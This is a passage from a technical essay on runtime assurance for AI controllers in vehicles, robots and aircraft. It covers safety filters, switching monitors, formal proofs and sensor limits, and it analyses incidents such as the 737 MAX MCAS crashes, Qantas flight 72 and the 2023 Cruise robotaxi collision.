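The Simplex architecture either passes on the AI's command or replaces it completely. In the wall example, the vehicle at 3.0 m/s accelerates as hard as it can, and the one at 3.2 m/s brakes as hard as it can. Hobbs and colleagues describe another method, active set invariance filtering, which alters the AI's command only as much as safety requires.

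The filter limits how fast the margin may shrink. A common form of the condition is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*,

where *k* is a positive constant that the designers choose. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but has to shrink more and more slowly as it approaches zero. At zero, it can't shrink at all. If some available command always satisfies the condition, *h* is called a control barrier function. The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the one the AI asked for.

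When the vehicle is approaching the wall at speed *v* with acceleration *u*, its margin changes at the rate −2*v*(1 + *u*). The condition therefore becomes

*u* ≤ *kh*/(2*v*) − 1.

With *k* equal to 1, the vehicle at 8 m and 3.0 m/s has a margin of 7 and may accelerate at up to 0.17 m/s². At 3.2 m/s the margin is 5.76, and the vehicle must brake at 0.1 m/s² or more. The small difference in speed now changes the command only slightly. When the margin reaches zero, the filter requires full braking, as the backup would.

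A larger *k* lets the AI act freely for longer but makes the intervention more abrupt. With *k* equal to 2, the faster vehicle could accelerate at 0.8 m/s². But the formula holds only if the filter adjusts the command continuously. If the vehicle held that acceleration for half a second, it would be 6.3 m from the wall at 3.6 m/s, which is outside the recoverable region. A filter that acts at intervals therefore needs a smaller *k* or extra margin.

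Finding a suitable *h* is the hard part. The distance to the wall doesn't work, because a command changes the vehicle's acceleration, which has no immediate effect on how fast the distance is shrinking, so the condition would place no limit on the command. The margin 2*d* − *v*² works because it includes the speed. Once designers have such a function, they don't strictly need a backup controller, though Hobbs and colleagues advise having one in case the filter finds no permissible command.

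In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that for some machines these filters must solve a difficult optimisation problem to find the closest safe command, and that it is hard to guarantee an answer before the next command is due. They also say that filters cause chattering, or rapid changes in the command, while Hobbs and colleagues recommend filters as a way to eliminate it.

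The two groups may have different conditions in mind. In the wall example, the permitted acceleration changes smoothly as the margin shrinks, but Jäger and colleagues are concerned with systems close to the edge of the region, where small fluctuations in the state can repeatedly turn the safety constraint on and off.

Another compromise is to blend the two commands and give the backup more weight as danger approaches. Jäger and colleagues warn that the commands can cancel each other out. If the AI steers left around a pillar and the backup steers right, their average goes straight into the pillar.

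### Switching back and forth

Suppose a robot is following a forklift that drives at a steady 2 m/s. The AI always accelerates at 1 m/s², the backup always brakes at 1 m/s², and the monitor checks every half second whether the robot could still match the forklift's speed before touching it. When the robot is 20 cm behind and moving at the same speed, the monitor rejects the AI's command and the backup brakes. Half a second later the gap is 32.5 cm and growing, so the monitor returns control to the AI. The AI accelerates for a second before the monitor intervenes again. After another half second of braking, the robot is again 20 cm behind the forklift and moving at the same speed. It never hits the forklift, but it keeps alternating between full acceleration and full braking.

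In one of the water-tank simulations by Maderbacher and colleagues, the AI kept the inflow at a constant high rate. Once the tanks were nearly full, control passed rapidly back and forth between the AI and the backup. Hobbs and colleagues note that such switching can wear out motors and valves, interrupt other equipment and make passengers uncomfortable.

The robot behaves like this because its monitor is unlatched, meaning that it returns control as soon as the reason for the takeover has gone. A latched monitor leaves the backup in charge until a separate release condition holds. Hobbs and colleagues give three examples of such conditions:

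- The backup has been in control for a set time.
- The system has reached a particular state.
- A person has looked into the problem and returned control to the primary controller.

If the robot's monitor kept control until the gap was at least 1 m, each cycle would last six seconds instead of two. The latch would make the ride less jerky, but the cycles would continue because the AI would accelerate the same way each time it regained control. The monitor could end the cycles by requiring a person to restart the AI after several takeovers in a row, but the robot would then do nothing useful until someone came.

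A release condition usually has to be stricter than the condition for taking over. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. For example, a thermostat may turn the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C so that the boiler doesn't keep starting and stopping around 20 °C.

Jäger and colleagues tested hysteresis on a simulated wheeled robot whose AI was supposed to follow a path. Their monitor returned control to the AI once the robot was back inside a small region around the path. Requiring the robot to come closer to the path, to within 90% or 80% of that region's limit, made no systematic difference. They attribute this to the recoverable region, which extended well beyond the small one and so already left a wide enough gap between the points where the monitor took control and gave it back.

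### Proving that the rule works

The argument that the vehicle never leaves the recoverable region takes only a few lines, but it is easy to overlook a case in a real system with several controllers and a delay between checks. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues worked out a general version of the argument and checked it with PVS, a program for constructing and verifying proofs. They work at NASA, which wants to use machine-learning software in aircraft.

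Their framework uses three conditions. *S* is the safety rule, such as staying clear of the wall. *M* is what the monitor checks, and the AI may act only while it holds. *G* describes states that the backup can deal with. To prove that the whole system always obeys *S*, engineers have to prove three statements about its parts:

1. At the start, *S* holds, and so does at least one of *M* and *G*.
2. If the system starts in a safe state and the AI acts under the monitor's supervision, *S* continues to hold. If *M* fails, *G* holds by the time the monitor notices.
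3. If *G* holds when the backup takes over, *S* holds for as long as the backup runs.

The time between checks matters for the second statement. *M* depends on the state of the system and not on the AI's latest command, so it has to allow for the worst thing the AI could do before the next check. In the wall example with half-second checks, *M* could be the condition *v*² + 2*v* + 0.5 ≤ 2*d*, which ensures the vehicle is still recoverable after half a second of full acceleration.

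The proof treats the AI as a black box. In Slagel and colleagues' example, which also involves a vehicle approaching a wall, they assume only that the AI's acceleration is positive and has an upper limit. The vehicle starts at rest and can brake as hard as it can accelerate. They say that the proof process helped them discover how often the monitor has to check. If the vehicle starts 8 m from the point it must not pass and can accelerate and brake at up to 1 m/s², the monitor can wait at most about 2.8 seconds between checks. In that time, a vehicle at full acceleration covers 4 m and reaches 2.8 m/s, and it needs exactly the remaining 4 m to stop.

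The basic framework lets the backup run indefinitely. To add a rule for returning control to the AI, engineers choose a further condition *N*. They have to show that *N* stays true under the backup once it becomes true, that *M* holds whenever *N* does, and that the backup can reach a state where *N* is true. Without the last property, the system would be safe, but the AI might never get control back.

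In a later paper, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (2024), the same group applied the method to several drone operations. The proofs again yielded requirements for how often the sensors must take measurements. An engineer could easily have set such a figure by guesswork, and ordinary tests might not have revealed a wrong guess.

These proofs show that the switching rule works for the mathematical model of the system. Slagel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address the many difficulties of using runtime assurance in an industrial product. Hobbs and colleagues recommend verifying each component separately, with explicit assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. For example, the monitor's proof might assume that its position data are accurate to within 10 cm, and the people responsible for the sensors would then have to guarantee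 that accuracy.

### Giving the AI more room

A switching rule can be safe and still override the AI too often. A monitor that always kept the vehicle parked would satisfy the safety rule, and real monitors often have a milder form of this problem. For systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, no general method can calculate exactly which states are reachable. Verification tools therefore include some states that the system could never reach. If one of those states breaks a safety rule, the tool can't certify a starting point that is actually safe, and the monitor will override the AI there unnecessarily.

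Maderbacher and colleagues let the monitor enlarge its certified region during operation. When the AI proposes a command that leads outside the region, the monitor analyses what the backup would do from the new state. They call this analysis a proof on demand. If it shows that the backup would return safely to the known region, or stay safe indefinitely in a new one, the monitor adds all the states along the way to the certified region and lets the AI proceed. If the proof fails, the monitor can search for a "patch", a short series of commands that brings the system back. The patch then becomes part of the backup.

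In one example, a single number has to stay between −3 and 8, and an AI tries to push it as high as possible. The certified region initially runs from −1 to 2. When the AI proposes a move to 4, the monitor finds that the backup can recover from there and extends the region. A move to 6 fails the analysis because the original backup would let the number keep rising past 8. The search then finds a patch of two downward commands that makes 6 recoverable. After one more patch, the AI can go right up to 8.

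In a more realistic test, a simulated racing car drove on the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. It had to stay on the track and could spend no more than two units of time on the kerbs. The backup steered the car to the centre line and stopped it. The monitor needed many proofs during the first lap, but the number later levelled off at about 40 per lap because the AI mostly drove through places the monitor had already certified.

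Each proof covers a small box of states around the one the AI proposed, so that the monitor can reuse the result. Over 7.5 laps, with no region certified in advance, a monitor using the smallest boxes extended the certified region 2,945 times and took over 123 times. With boxes four times as wide, it needed only 803 extensions but took over 268 times, because it is harder to prove that every state in a larger box is safe.

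Deciding whether to switch took about 10 milliseconds on a desktop computer. A proof on demand took less than a second, which may be too slow for a machine that needs a new command several times a second. Maderbacher and colleagues suggest that the backup could then act while the computer finishes the proof for future use. Ten laps with the patch search took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 at Silverstone, so the team recommends running the search in a simulator before the system goes into service.

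Others have tried to design better backups. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) look for the backup with the largest safe region that can also return the system to normal operation by a deadline. They use a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that keeps falling while the backup is in control. Theirs grows with the square of the distance from the target state. To bring a system from a distance of 4 to a distance of 1 within ten steps, the backup has to reduce this quantity by about 24% per step, or by about 43% if it has only five steps. If no backup can meet the deadline, the designers may have to extend it.

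Adhikary and Dey also design several backups that run at different rates, since a controller that runs less often leaves more computing time for other tasks. The monitor selects only from backups whose safe region contains the current state. When the system returns to its normal operating region, the primary controller takes over again.

Jäger and colleagues likewise use several backups, but they combine regions calculated in advance with information about the path ahead. Their robot, designed to deliver parcels, must stay within 1 m of its path. How far it can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends. A single region for all possible bends would have to allow for the worst one, so they calculate a separate region for each range of bends. The monitor uses only the regions for the bends the robot is about to encounter. The AI may continue as long as at least one backup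 could recover.

They first tested this in a simulation that used the same equations of motion as the advance calculations. To imitate a faulty AI, they reversed its steering for three seconds. The robot stayed within 1 m of the path in all 4,000 runs, and looking one control step ahead was enough. Having both backups available gave the AI slightly more room. The monitor let the robot stray 0.44 m on average before intervening, compared with 0.41 m or 0.39 m when it had only one backup, depending on which.

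The real robot was much harder to protect, because the equations left out effects such as wheel slip. Jäger and colleagues compensated by making the monitor look further ahead, which causes it to intervene earlier. They drove the robot around circles of three sizes and again introduced steering faults. These were the largest distances from the path:

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Backup designed for 1 m/s | Backup designed for 1.5 m/s | Both backups |
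|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

Only the longest look-ahead kept the robot within 1 m in every test, although half a second had seemed long enough in a more detailed simulator. At half a second, the robot stayed within the limit with either backup alone but not with both, so adding the second backup, which in theory gave the AI more room, reduced the safety margin in practice.

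The switching decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and never more than 4.2, while the robot needed a new command only every 50 milliseconds. This speed is the main advantage over proofs on demand, although the advance calculation took about 100 minutes for each backup.

In the last trial, a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person drove the robot along an urban test track three times, with the monitor's look-ahead set to 0.6 seconds. Apart from brief takeovers at the start and end of the track, the backups intervened about once per run, for about a second at most, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 m from its path. But three runs are too few to learn much from about rare failures, and the look-ahead was shorter than the only one that had worked in all the tests with steering faults.

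## Whether the monitor avoids beliefs or only has simpler ones

In one of Jäger and colleagues' tests, the delivery robot strayed more than 11 m from its path. Its monitor was applying the switching rule correctly, but the rule's equations left out wheel slip. This points to an objection to any automatic override. A monitor needs sensors to establish the system's state and a model to predict what will happen next, so it seems to avoid relying on the AI's beliefs only by relying on its own. Hobbs and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that safety guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly.

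A small error in the monitor's assumptions can make it intervene too late. The monitor in the wall example assumes that full braking slows the vehicle by 1 m/s each second, so a vehicle moving at 3 m/s needs 4.5 m to stop. If spilt oil reduces the braking to 0.4 m/s each second, the vehicle needs 11.25 m. A monitor that still assumes the original braking rate will let the AI keep driving well past the last point where the vehicle could stop before the wall.

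### Fewer beliefs, fixed in advance

The usual reply is that the monitor has fewer beliefs than the AI, and that engineers fix them in advance and can check them. A laser scanner that trips the brakes has to establish that something is in the way, but not what it is. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In one, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the car's software kept reclassifying a pedestrian and as a result ignored the pedestrian's presence. A monitor that doesn't classify obstacles can't make this mistake. The paper also shows mathematically that a vehicle can avoid obstacles if it knows which areas they occupy, even if it can't tell one obstacle from another.

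A monitor with fewer beliefs is also more likely to be right about all of them. Wan and colleagues give the example of a monitor that estimates 13 quantities, each with a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 ranges are right is only 51%.

Their kind of monitor also doesn't use the belief that misled the warehouse robot. It permits only commands that are safe wherever a person might be in the region the scanner marks out, so it never needs to estimate the probability that someone is there. It still relies on the scanner's accuracy and the brakes' strength, but engineers can measure both on a test track.

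So the reply is right that a monitor can need much less. Fixing its beliefs in advance keeps them from drifting as a learning system's can, but it also means they won't update when conditions change, such as when the floor gets oily.

### When the evidence can't separate two situations

A monitor with a correct model and working sensors may still lack the evidence it needs. Wan and colleagues' first theorem gives the conditions for a guarantee that holds for any AI. Their second theorem sets a limit on what any monitor can achieve with a given amount of evidence.

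Suppose the dock is either empty or has a worker behind the crates, so that driving on is safe in the first situation and dangerous in the second. Three numbers describe the monitor's position:

- *δ* measures how well its evidence separates the two situations. It is the largest difference between them in the probability of any result the monitor could observe. It is 0 if the scanner's readings are equally likely in both, and 1 if they always reveal which is which.
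- *α* is the monitor's risk, the highest acceptable probability that it permits a dangerous action when the worker is there.
- *β* is the probability that it refuses to let the robot drive on when the dock is empty.

The theorem is that

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

The proof starts with the case where the worker is there, in which the monitor permits driving on with a probability of at most *α*. Its decision depends only on its evidence, so that probability can be at most *δ* higher when the dock is empty. On an empty dock, the monitor therefore permits driving on with a probability of at most *α* + *δ* and refuses the rest of the time.

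If *δ* is 0.1 and the monitor may take a risk of only 0.01, it can let the robot drive onto an empty dock at most 11% of the time, so it must refuse at least 89% of the time. To refuse only 5% of the time at the same risk, it would need evidence with a *δ* of at least 0.94.

Taking more readings may help. For a simple type of sensor with random errors, Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit on *δ* that grows with the square root of the number of readings, so a hundred readings give a limit ten times higher than one reading does. But if the crates block the laser completely, *δ* stays at 0 however many readings the scanner takes.

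The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor reaches its decision, so an AI with the same evidence faces the same limit. If the robot never refuses an empty dock and *δ* is 0.1, it must drive on at least 90% of the time when the worker is there. The robot can accept this because it expects a worker on only one trip in 10,000. A monitor with a strict limit on *α* can't allow it, so it has to make unnecessary stops.

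Wan and colleagues describe three ways out:

1. Designers can rule out the dangerous situation in advance. They might fence off the dock and fit a gate that cuts the robots' power when it opens.
2. The monitor can permit only actions that are safe in both situations, such as taking the pallet to another dock with a clear view.
3. If no such action exists, the backup can take over and stop the robot.

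A monitor that has to guard against the worst case has only these options, although people who deliberately accept some risk have others. The first option still relies on the belief that nobody can get past the fence, but designers can inspect the fence before the robot starts work.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The theorem is about evidence that is too weak, but evidence can also be strong and false, as in two well-documented aviation cases. Although neither aircraft had a Simplex monitor, each had an automatic system that could move the controls against the pilots' wishes when its data indicated danger.

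The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. A wing loses lift if this angle becomes too large. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. According to a summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, the only source of data for MCAS was a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The aircraft had a second sensor, but MCAS didn't compare the two.

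MCAS could act repeatedly on the same false reading. The pilots could trim the nose back up and cut the electric power to the trim system, but Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed. The aircraft had behaved similarly on its previous flight, when the crew used the checklist for a runaway stabiliser. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes KNKT's finding that the use of this checklist was not recorded in the aircraft's log, so the next crew had no warning from it.

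The design also relied on a belief about the pilots. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed official guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. KNKT concluded that the assumptions about crew responses and the repeated activations were wrong.

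Five months later, a similar malfunction caused another 737 MAX to crash in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board (HeraldNet, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*). Regulators then grounded the fleet. Boeing redesigned MCAS to act only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. It also limited MCAS so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Requiring the sensors to agree makes a false belief less likely, and the other changes limit the harm if both sensors are wrong in the same way.

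### Qantas flight 72

An aircraft can run into trouble even when it compares several sensors. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. It was comparing data from three units that measured its motion and the air around it when one of them began to send brief false values, or spikes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) concludes that the unit was probably attaching the value of one quantity to the label of another.

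The flight computers compared the angle-of-attack readings from all three units and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two differed too much from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This method handled a single spike very well but could fail if two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. About two minutes after the trouble began, the computers responded to such spikes by pitching the nose down.

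The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds. The computers' command lasted less than two seconds, but the movement was so sudden that almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. The aircraft fell 690 feet before returning to its cruising height, and a second, milder dive followed less than three minutes after the first. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the twelve crew were injured, twelve people seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed safely.

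Eight days later, Airbus told crews to switch off a unit if a particular fault message appeared. It then rewrote the software. According to ATSB (2011), the new version has no 1.2-second waiting period, checks whether each unit's readings are jumping about, and ignores a suspect unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate within the certification limit for an event of this severity. But it shows that a rule engineers can check may still contain a mistake they miss. The developers' peer reviews, safety assessment, tests and simulations all failed to expose the problem. The advantage of a simple rule was clearer afterwards, when investigators could identify the exact pattern of spikes that defeated it and Airbus could remove the flaw. Doing this for a large neural network would have been much harder.

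### Checking whether the model still fits

Qantas's flight computers compared sensors with one another, whereas a method called ModelPlex compares measurements with the mathematical model behind the safety proof. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that this check is necessary because a safety proof about a model applies to the real machine only to the extent that the model is adequate.

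With ModelPlex, engineers first prove that every run of the model is safe. Software then derives a formula from the model and proves the formula correct. While the machine is running, the monitor puts each new set of measurements into the formula along with the previous set. The formula is true if the model allows the change from one to the other. If it is false, the safety proof may no longer apply, and the backup takes over. An ordinary Simplex monitor checks whether the AI's commands are safe according to the model, whereas ModelPlex also checks whether the surroundings are behaving as the model predicts. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses ModelPlex to find where a driving simulation departs from a formal model of safe driving.

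*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to imprecise sensors. Suppose the sensor reads 3 m/s when the vehicle in the wall example starts braking fully, and 2.8 m/s half a second later. If each reading could be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s, the vehicle slowed by at most 0.4 m/s. The model requires it to slow by 0.5 m/s, so something is wrong, perhaps oil on the floor.

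The monitor may detect this too late. It can discard a command that the model forbids before the command takes effect, but it can detect oil on the floor only after the oil has affected the vehicle. Mitsch and Platzer's proof of recovery for this case assumes that the backup steps in where the deviation began and that the model holds from then on. Neither assumption holds here. ModelPlex can detect that the stopping distance is no longer 4.5 m, but it can't restore the grip. A robot could get an earlier warning by testing its brakes lightly while it still had plenty of room.

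Slow drift is harder to detect than a sudden change. Suppose a forklift drives at a steady speed and the robot's sensor measures it to within 0.1 m/s. The readings are 2.00, 2.08, 2.16 and 2.24 m/s. Each is close enough to the one before it that a monitor comparing only neighbouring readings detects no problem. But the first reading means the forklift's speed is at most 2.10 m/s and the last means it is at least 2.14 m/s, so no steady speed fits them all. Mitsch and Platzer's improved monitor detects the drift by narrowing the range of possible speeds with every reading.

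In simulations, the monitors classified every step correctly when the sensors were perfect. With imprecise sensors, 94% of the steps that the monitor accepted in a water-tank example actually fit the model, as did 100% in a train-control example.

These guarantees assume that each sensor's error stays within a known limit, so a broken sensor can still defeat the monitor. This kind of check would probably have caught spikes like those on Qantas flight 72, because an aircraft's angle of attack can't jump back and forth that fast. It would be less likely to catch a sensor that is always wrong by the same amount, because the changes between its readings may look normal.

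### Separate sensing for the monitor

Perception Simplex gives the monitor its own way of finding obstacles. Bansal and colleagues use an AI-based driving system as the primary controller. Part of the monitor is a much simpler program that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The program moves up each vertical column of laser points and calculates the slope from one point to the next. On a level road the slope is close to zero, and a change of more than 10 degrees means a beam has hit an obstacle.

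Because this is ordinary geometry, the researchers could prove how tall an obstacle must be for the program to detect it at each distance. They then calculated how fast the car could go and still stop in time. For an obstacle 0.75 m high, the limit was 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. By their formula, a car at that speed needs about 21 m to stop, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 m in clear air.

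The researchers tested the program on recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars that contained 7,565 obstacles that the car could have hit. An automatic comparison with the data's labels suggested that the program had missed 163. The researchers checked these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels. In the other ten, the program had detected a vehicle but split it into pieces, so they counted no missed obstacles. This is a strong result, but all the recordings were made in clear weather, and many showed the same obstacles in successive frames, so there were far fewer than 7,565 independent tests.

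They also ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle. In a third of these, they made the AI fail to detect the vehicle. In those runs, the monitor did as well as a car that braked fully from the start when the speed was below the limit, but there were more collisions above it.

The safe speed depends on the weather. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range from 100 m to 10 m, which would lower the safe speed to about 12 m/s. Dense fog cuts the range to 1 m. The program has to detect some road in front of the obstacle, and the lowest laser beam reaches the road 3.9 m away, so in dense fog the guarantee doesn't apply at any speed.

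The monitor isn't entirely independent of the AI either. It brakes only for obstacles missing from the AI's list. If a deer jumps into the road and the AI then detects it, the monitor releases the brakes, even if the car goes on to hit the deer. Bansal and colleagues designed it this way because swerving to avoid a deer might cause a worse crash, and their monitor can't compare the two outcomes. The guarantee therefore covers only obstacles the AI fails to detect.

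In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the monitor use more information from the AI. Perception Simplex often stops for obstacles in the next lane because it doesn't know where the lanes are. The new design uses the AI's lane markings to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane but only ease off the accelerator for those in the next. The researchers allow this because, in their model, the AI's lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other. They prove that the monitor can't safely use any result that the AI's obstacle detection depends on, since one mistake could then mislead both the monitor and the obstacle detection.

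They tested three versions in simulation, with ten runs of each in each situation. The AI failed to detect the obstacle every time.

| | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Neither version with a monitor completed the route when the obstacle was in the car's own lane, because each run ended when the car stopped. In a separate test with a different driving system, the monitor sent the AI the missed obstacle's location so that the AI could plan a way round it. The car completed 29 of 39 runs.

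The improvement is large, but it brings back some dependence on the AI's beliefs. If the AI misses a stopped car and also places the lane markings too far to one side, the monitor may place that car in the next lane and fail to brake. Suppose the AI has made both kinds of mistake, and each has an even chance of causing a failure when nothing blocks it. By the researchers' formulas, the probability of a failure is then 75% with no monitor, 50% with Perception Simplex, and 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex if there is also an even chance that the lane error misleads the monitor.

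The researchers exclude this case from their guarantee and assume that the lane detection is correct. That seems optimistic, because one neural network detects both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so whatever causes errors in one could cause errors in the other. The monitor is a separate program, which protects against the AI misreading the data, but it also uses lidar data. Protecting against wrong data would require a separate sensor, and the researchers assume that no sensor fails.

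### A stop button and the person who presses it

A manual stop button needs no sensors or model of its own. It sends a signal when someone presses it, so a false reading of the dock can't affect it, but that person has to see the danger first.

A person can be much better placed to do this than a scanner. If the warehouse robot's model of its operators is right, they miss a danger 10% of the time and stop the robot needlessly 5% of the time. Wan and colleagues' theorem then implies that the operators' evidence has a *δ* of at least 0.85. A scanner with a *δ* of 0.1 can't match this, however good its software is. But the operators have this advantage only while they can see the worker. From the robot's side of the crates, they might do no better than the camera.

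If nobody is watching, the button does nothing and the robot drives on. In manual driving, the robot moves only while someone holds the pendant's switch, so it stays still when nobody is there. But the person holding the switch still has to notice the worker and let go.

A person who sees the danger may still be unable to correct it if an automatic system can overrule them. The captain of Qantas flight 72 noticed the dive immediately and made the right correction, but for about two seconds it had no effect.

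## What the override covers, and whether it has a safe state to fall back to

An override can help only if its designers wrote a rule for the danger at hand and its fallback action can still avert it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a hard turn and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up. It succeeded because its designers had written a rule for exactly this danger and because its one manoeuvre could still save the aircraft.

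### What the rules and the backup leave out

A monitor enforces only the rules its designers give it. Hobbs and colleagues write each rule as a function of the system's state that must never fall below zero, and the guarantee covers only those functions. Auto GCAS has a rule for avoiding the ground but none for avoiding other aircraft, so engineers developed a separate system to prevent mid-air collisions. The warehouse robot's scanner and brakes keep it from hitting people, but they would not stop it from delivering the wrong pallet or parking across a fire exit.

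Enforcing one rule can also cause harm that the rule doesn't cover. Pulling up hard while refuelling in the air could be disastrous, so Auto GCAS must not act then. It also must not act during landings or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Its requirements rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, so the designers deliberately gave up some protection. Hobbs and colleagues admit that this ranking looks odd for a collision-avoidance system, but say it was critical to the system's acceptance.

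The backup manoeuvre also limits what the override can cover. Auto GCAS must stay inactive if the aircraft is flying too slowly or its angle of attack is too high. The monitor could detect that such an aircraft is heading for the ground, but the system would have no manoeuvre to recover it. The aircraft is outside the recoverable region, and only a better backup would help.

### Where different machines can wait

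A backup has to bring the machine into a fallback state, a condition in which it can remain. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, suggest that a driverless car could steer to the side of the road and stop, and that a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site. Fast fixed-wing aircraft could fly in circles that don't cross, to give people time to intervene. The aircraft can circle only until their fuel runs low, so this fallback state is temporary.

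Hobbs and colleagues work out two fallback states for a spacecraft approaching another that is in a circular orbit. It can stay at a fixed distance directly ahead of or behind the target. Or it can coast around the target in an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, provided half the width is at least the minimum safe distance. Neither uses fuel in the mathematical model, but a tiny disturbance is enough to push the spacecraft out of either state, so in practice it needs a controller to steer it back.

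Standing still seems much simpler for a ground robot, but its safety depends on where the robot is and what is around it. In two incidents in San Francisco, driverless taxis failed in opposite ways. Neither company has described its cars as having a verified Simplex backup, but both had programmed them to respond cautiously to trouble.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, but hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from reports that Cruise commissioned from a law firm and an engineering firm.

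| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car's software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and find the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
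| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The collision triggered the fallback, and the car's classification of the collision determined which fallback it used. According to Cruise, the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because it had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over in effect relied on the assumptions that nobody was under the car and that there was a lane to pull into. Because of an error in its map, the car did not detect that it was already in the outermost lane.

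The classification relied on what the car had been tracking just before the impact, and the car had last recognised the pedestrian as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. So the fallback depended on the same model of its surroundings that had just failed. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software didn't identify them.

The car stopped because a much cruder signal, a slipping wheel, showed that something was wrong, even though the car never detected that someone was trapped. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

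Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the industry's definition requires only a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and doesn't guarantee minimal risk. This car waited a twentieth of a second after the collision before moving. He argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff, and should not move until it knows where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it.

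In November 2023, Cruise, which has since ceased operations, recalled the software in 950 cars. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2025), quotes Cruise's statement that a car with the update "would have remained stationary" in the October collision. Koopman advises readers to assume that the commissioned reports present the company as favourably as possible, but even those reports support the main criticism, that the car moved without knowing what it had hit.

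He also suggests a reason for the haste. Cruise had faced intense criticism for earlier incidents in which its cars stopped and blocked traffic.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) describes videos of driverless Waymo taxis stopping at dark signals, some in the middle of the intersection, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

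According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than workers could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes Waymo's admission that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

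Here the trigger was a car's uncertainty about a junction, and the fallback relied on someone resolving it soon. That is reasonable when cars need help one at a time. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and usually receive five. If a power cut raises the number to 40 a minute, 300 cars will be waiting after 15 minutes, and the last of them will wait another 15. The staff are overwhelmed because the power cut is a common cause, which makes many cars uncertain at once.

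Waymo told a city hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut had disrupted mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of stopped cars could block rescuers after an earthquake.

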